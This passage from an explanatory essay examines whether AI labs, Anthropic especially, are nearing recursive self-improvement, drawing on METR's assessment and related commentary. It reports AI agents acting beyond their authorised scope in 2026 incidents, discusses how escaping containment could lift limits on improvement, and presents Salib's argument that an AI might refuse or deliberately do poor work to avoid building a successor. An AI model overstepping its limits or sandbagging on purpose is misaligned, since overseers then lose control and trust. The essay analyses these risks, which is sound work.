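4. The company trains the new model, and its staff start using it for step 2.

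Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), explains why the laboratories' improvement loops might speed up. A better model takes over more of the coding and experiments, so its successor arrives sooner and takes over still more. Each round also leaves people less time to check that the new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next one.

People set the tasks and the resources, and decide which agents may exchange messages and which tests count, although language models do some of the grading. People share more of the work on the search space and the learning rule with models, because a model can write the code for a new training method that a researcher then accepts or rejects. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its language model Claude wrote 80% of the code the company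 merged in May 2026.

Writing code is different from deciding what to build. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities. It hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so outsiders can do little to check them. The blogger thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But fast growth from a very low starting point is weak evidence about the last part of the work, which may be the hardest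 to hand over.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders have mostly had to rely on company figures like these. In August 2026, Anthropic gave much fuller access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks there. They held about fifteen interviews and saw staff surveys, records of training, and test scores for unreleased models.

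METR published its findings on 5 November. Its main conclusion, as thezvi quotes it, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, twelve months bring as much progress as 23 months used to (18 to 34 months across the interval).

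Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and is only 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

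According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the factor of 1.7 Anthropic had earlier reported because it includes newer models that the company has not released. thezvi acknowledges that the public models alone fit a different account, in which one model was a large step forward but the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. The evidence against that account comes from models that outsiders can't test.

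The index also covers only tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means that if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI.

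METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic did use more computation, but its use was already growing before October 2025. Rodriguez adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR likewise thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

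Much of the other public evidence is weak. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR gives these answers little weight, because respondents put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR (2026) also judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusions about the risk from automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey.

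The amount of code merged is a more objective measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there can do. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI-written code took twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times the code would be only four times the work. Kwa presents the estimate as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

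Stronger evidence may exist, but Anthropic has kept it private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and help competitors go faster too.

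That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but it means the 80% figure is an informed judgement that other researchers can't test. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Critics quoted by Mother Jones also question METR's independence, because it needs the company's cooperation to do such work. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models.

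### A threshold that the company judges for itself

The factor of two matters partly because Anthropic's safety policy makes it a trigger for stronger precautions. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the trigger is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

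In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

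METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but suggests that they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Shortly before METR published the review, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks the company has already passed it.

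The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so a rule that depends on it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever applies it. Anthropic wrote this rule, holds most of the data and decides when it applies, so its position is much like that of a system judging its own progress. Outside reviewers help, but only as far as the company lets them see the data and publish their findings.

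### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, thinks people are confusing two kinds of feedback. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he defines *weak recursion* as a technology being an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Railways, for example, carried the materials for building more railways. *Strong recursion* would mean that a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball says that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

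Ball accepts METR's findings as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people usually did the specifying. The interviews support his suspicion, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. METR also reported signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

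Ball adds that ruling out training computation still leaves the computation companies use to run trained models. AI agents need it to write code and design experiments, and companies have greatly increased it. This is consistent with METR's claim that AI caused most of the speed-up, because AI does the work by running on this computation. But it means the loop depends on more and more money from outside.

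The distinction between weak and strong recursion is useful, though there is no sharp line between them. A company could let models choose experiments this year, research projects next year and long-term aims the year after. Each step might seem like a small extension of weak recursion, but together they would amount to strong recursion. Ball thinks people should keep practical control over AI development and supports laws to ensure this. For such laws to work, regulators would need to know who makes the decisions, which they could not learn from measuring how fast models improve.

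### What counts as the self

Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. If it includes Anthropic's staff, data centres and investors, then the company is improving itself, as companies often do. If the self is Claude alone, most of the improvement process happens outside it. Researchers who treat the self as purely structural can accept the broader definition, but it makes the claim of recursive self-improvement less remarkable.

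Salvaggio also argues that progress on tests with checkable answers does not show progress in everything research requires. He cites an experiment in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers and had to design, run and interpret the experiments. The agents handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed, and the researchers who had written the papers rejected the results.

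The experiment covered only two papers, and its agents used models older than Anthropic's best unreleased ones, so it is a poor guide to how long the weakness will last. But it identifies an ability that METR's index could easily miss, that of deciding what evidence would answer a question and when to give up on an approach. If models remain bad at this, people will have to keep making those decisions, and the loop will run no faster than people can make them.

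Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Many copies of one model may converge on the same ideas and amplify them. This is a danger for systems that learn only from their own output. Laboratory loops are less closed, because experiments can contradict a model's predictions and people bring in new data. The comparison will fit better if companies also let models choose the experiments and judge the results.

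### Whether the feedback could sustain itself

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much each new model speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss an economic model of this question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR published in July 2026.

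A simple calculation shows why both matter. Suppose each generation makes research $s$ times faster, and the next improvement of the same size needs $d$ times as much research. If generation $n$ takes time $T_n$ to develop, then

$$T_{n+1} = \frac{d}{s}\,T_n.$$

With $s = 1.5$ and $d = 1.2$, each generation takes 80% as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9.6 and the third about 7.7, and infinitely many generations would fit into five years. That is impossible, so $s$ or $d$ would have to change at some point, but a great deal might happen first. With $s = 1.5$ and $d = 1.8$, every model still makes research 50% faster, but progress slows, with the first three generations taking 12, 14.4 and about 17.3 months.

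METR's results don't show whether Anthropic's progress sped up once or is compounding. Rodriguez describes the company's test scores as following a line that suddenly became about twice as steep in October 2025. A single lasting speed-up would produce that shape, whereas compounding would make the line keep getting steeper. AI's growing share of the acceleration is a reason to expect compounding, but one year of scores, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, isn't enough to distinguish the two.

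Hardware and real-world testing could also slow the loop, as the computer scientist Peter Bentley has argued. Suppose a company needs nine months of thinking and coding to develop a model, then three months to train and physically test it. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, the total falls from 12 months to 3.9. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, the company would still need three months, so it could go at most four times as fast unless it also shortened the training and testing.

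AI can help develop AI to some extent, and AlphaEvolve has already cut Gemini's training time by 1%. METR saw no sign that limits on computation, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next twelve months. But it changed its view of these limits several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its current view. Building chip factories and testing drugs on patients take longer than software experiments, so these slower processes may limit progress more over several years than over one.

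### Whether a ceiling would prevent a catastrophe

Some people who follow this research fear a catastrophe very soon. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. It also quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Most people who worry about such risks expect them to be a few years away.

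If designer-fixed frames limit how far a system can improve itself, runaway improvement is less likely. If the biologists are right, an AI system will always need people to supply its aims, and people could stop supplying them. If evaluators are the limit, training on checkable tasks will produce systems that are excellent at those tasks and much weaker at everything else. A system that could write perfect code but not judge which research was worth doing would struggle to take over its own development.

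But a ceiling makes people safer only if it is below the level at which a system could do great harm. AlphaZero cannot exceed perfect play, but it far surpassed every human opponent well short of that limit. Code and mathematics also suit automatic checking, and skill in them carries over to breaking into computer systems. Ball, who doubts that strong recursion has begun, still thinks that weak recursion could greatly increase the dangers in cryptography, biomedicine and chemical design. So superhuman skill in one dangerous field might be enough for a catastrophe without open-ended improvement, particularly if people wanted to misuse it.

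Rapid progress adds to the danger even if it eventually stops. METR's assessment took eleven weeks. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, so the company completed at least one new model, and probably two, during the assessment. If a new model arrives every two months, an evaluator who needs three months to understand each one will always be behind.

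The frame that designers build can also differ from the one they intend. Box surfing in hide-and-seek was a harmless example, and it broke none of the simulator's rules. METR notes that in 2026 AI agents acted outside the scope their developers had authorised in several serious incidents, which led METR's president to give written testimony to the US Senate.

The argument that no algorithm can leave its frame offers little reassurance. At most, it applies to the frame as built, including any mistakes. People's safety depends on the frame its designers intended, which a program can leave without doing anything its code forbids. Evaluators have a similar problem, since a measured score can rise while the true score falls.

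These incidents do not show that a system has escaped the limits on its abilities, because getting into a computer it was not supposed to use does not by itself make an agent more intelligent. It might, however, give the agent computing power, data or access to its own code. Designers count on all three staying fixed, so a failure to contain a system could also remove a limit on its improvement.

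### When surprise is the aim

Ordinary safety testing tries to establish how a system will behave, which is harder when the system is meant to produce things nobody expected. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-Ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman describe a tension between controlling such systems and letting them be creative. Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) that the constant change in these systems makes them hard to predict, control and keep aligned with human aims.

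By Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system that is open-ended for its safety inspectors will keep surprising them, so a single inspection before release can't be enough. Inspectors who keep watching will get better at predicting what comes next, but they must watch for as long as the system runs and learn at least as fast as it changes.

A filter that rejected every unfamiliar result would also reject useful stepping stones, such as the detour through which POET's walker learned to stand upright.

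People don't need to predict everything a system will do to use it safely, because designers can restrict what it is able to affect. Nobody can foresee AlphaZero's moves, but they will be legal, and the worst outcome is a lost game. A program that searches for mathematical proofs on an isolated computer can surprise its users every day without much danger.

Confining a system to a closed environment works less well as its results become more useful. A new drug has to be used outside the simulation to treat patients, and a research agent needs tools, computing power and perhaps internet access. With each of these, unexpected results could cause harm in more ways. Designers can reduce the risk by having people or separate programs examine each result before anyone acts on it. The system can then improve only as fast as they can examine its results, and companies in a race will be tempted to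 avoid that delay.

### Why an AI system might not want a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib gives a reason to doubt that AI systems would improve themselves even if they could. He argues that a more capable successor could threaten the system that built it, much as advanced AI could threaten people. A system with its own goals would have a reason not to build a more intelligent successor that might not share them, unless it knew how to make the successor do what it wanted.

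The Löbian obstacle formalises part of this worry. But agents that accept good evidence instead of proof may decide the risk is worth taking, as many human developers have. A system might also expect people or a rival AI to replace it anyway, in which case building its own successor could be the safer choice.

Salib's argument also applies only to systems that have lasting goals, understand the danger and can't yet control a successor. A model without goals of its own would not have this reason to hold back. A system that learned to control its successors would lose its reason for caution, but people might be no better able to control them.

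In the laboratories, the company decides whether to build a successor. Claude writes code for the next model because Anthropic's staff ask it to. A model that objected would have to refuse or do the work badly, and its developers would probably regard this as a fault and train it away. The reluctance Salib describes could therefore slow a system that controlled its own development, but it offers much less protection while people make that decision.
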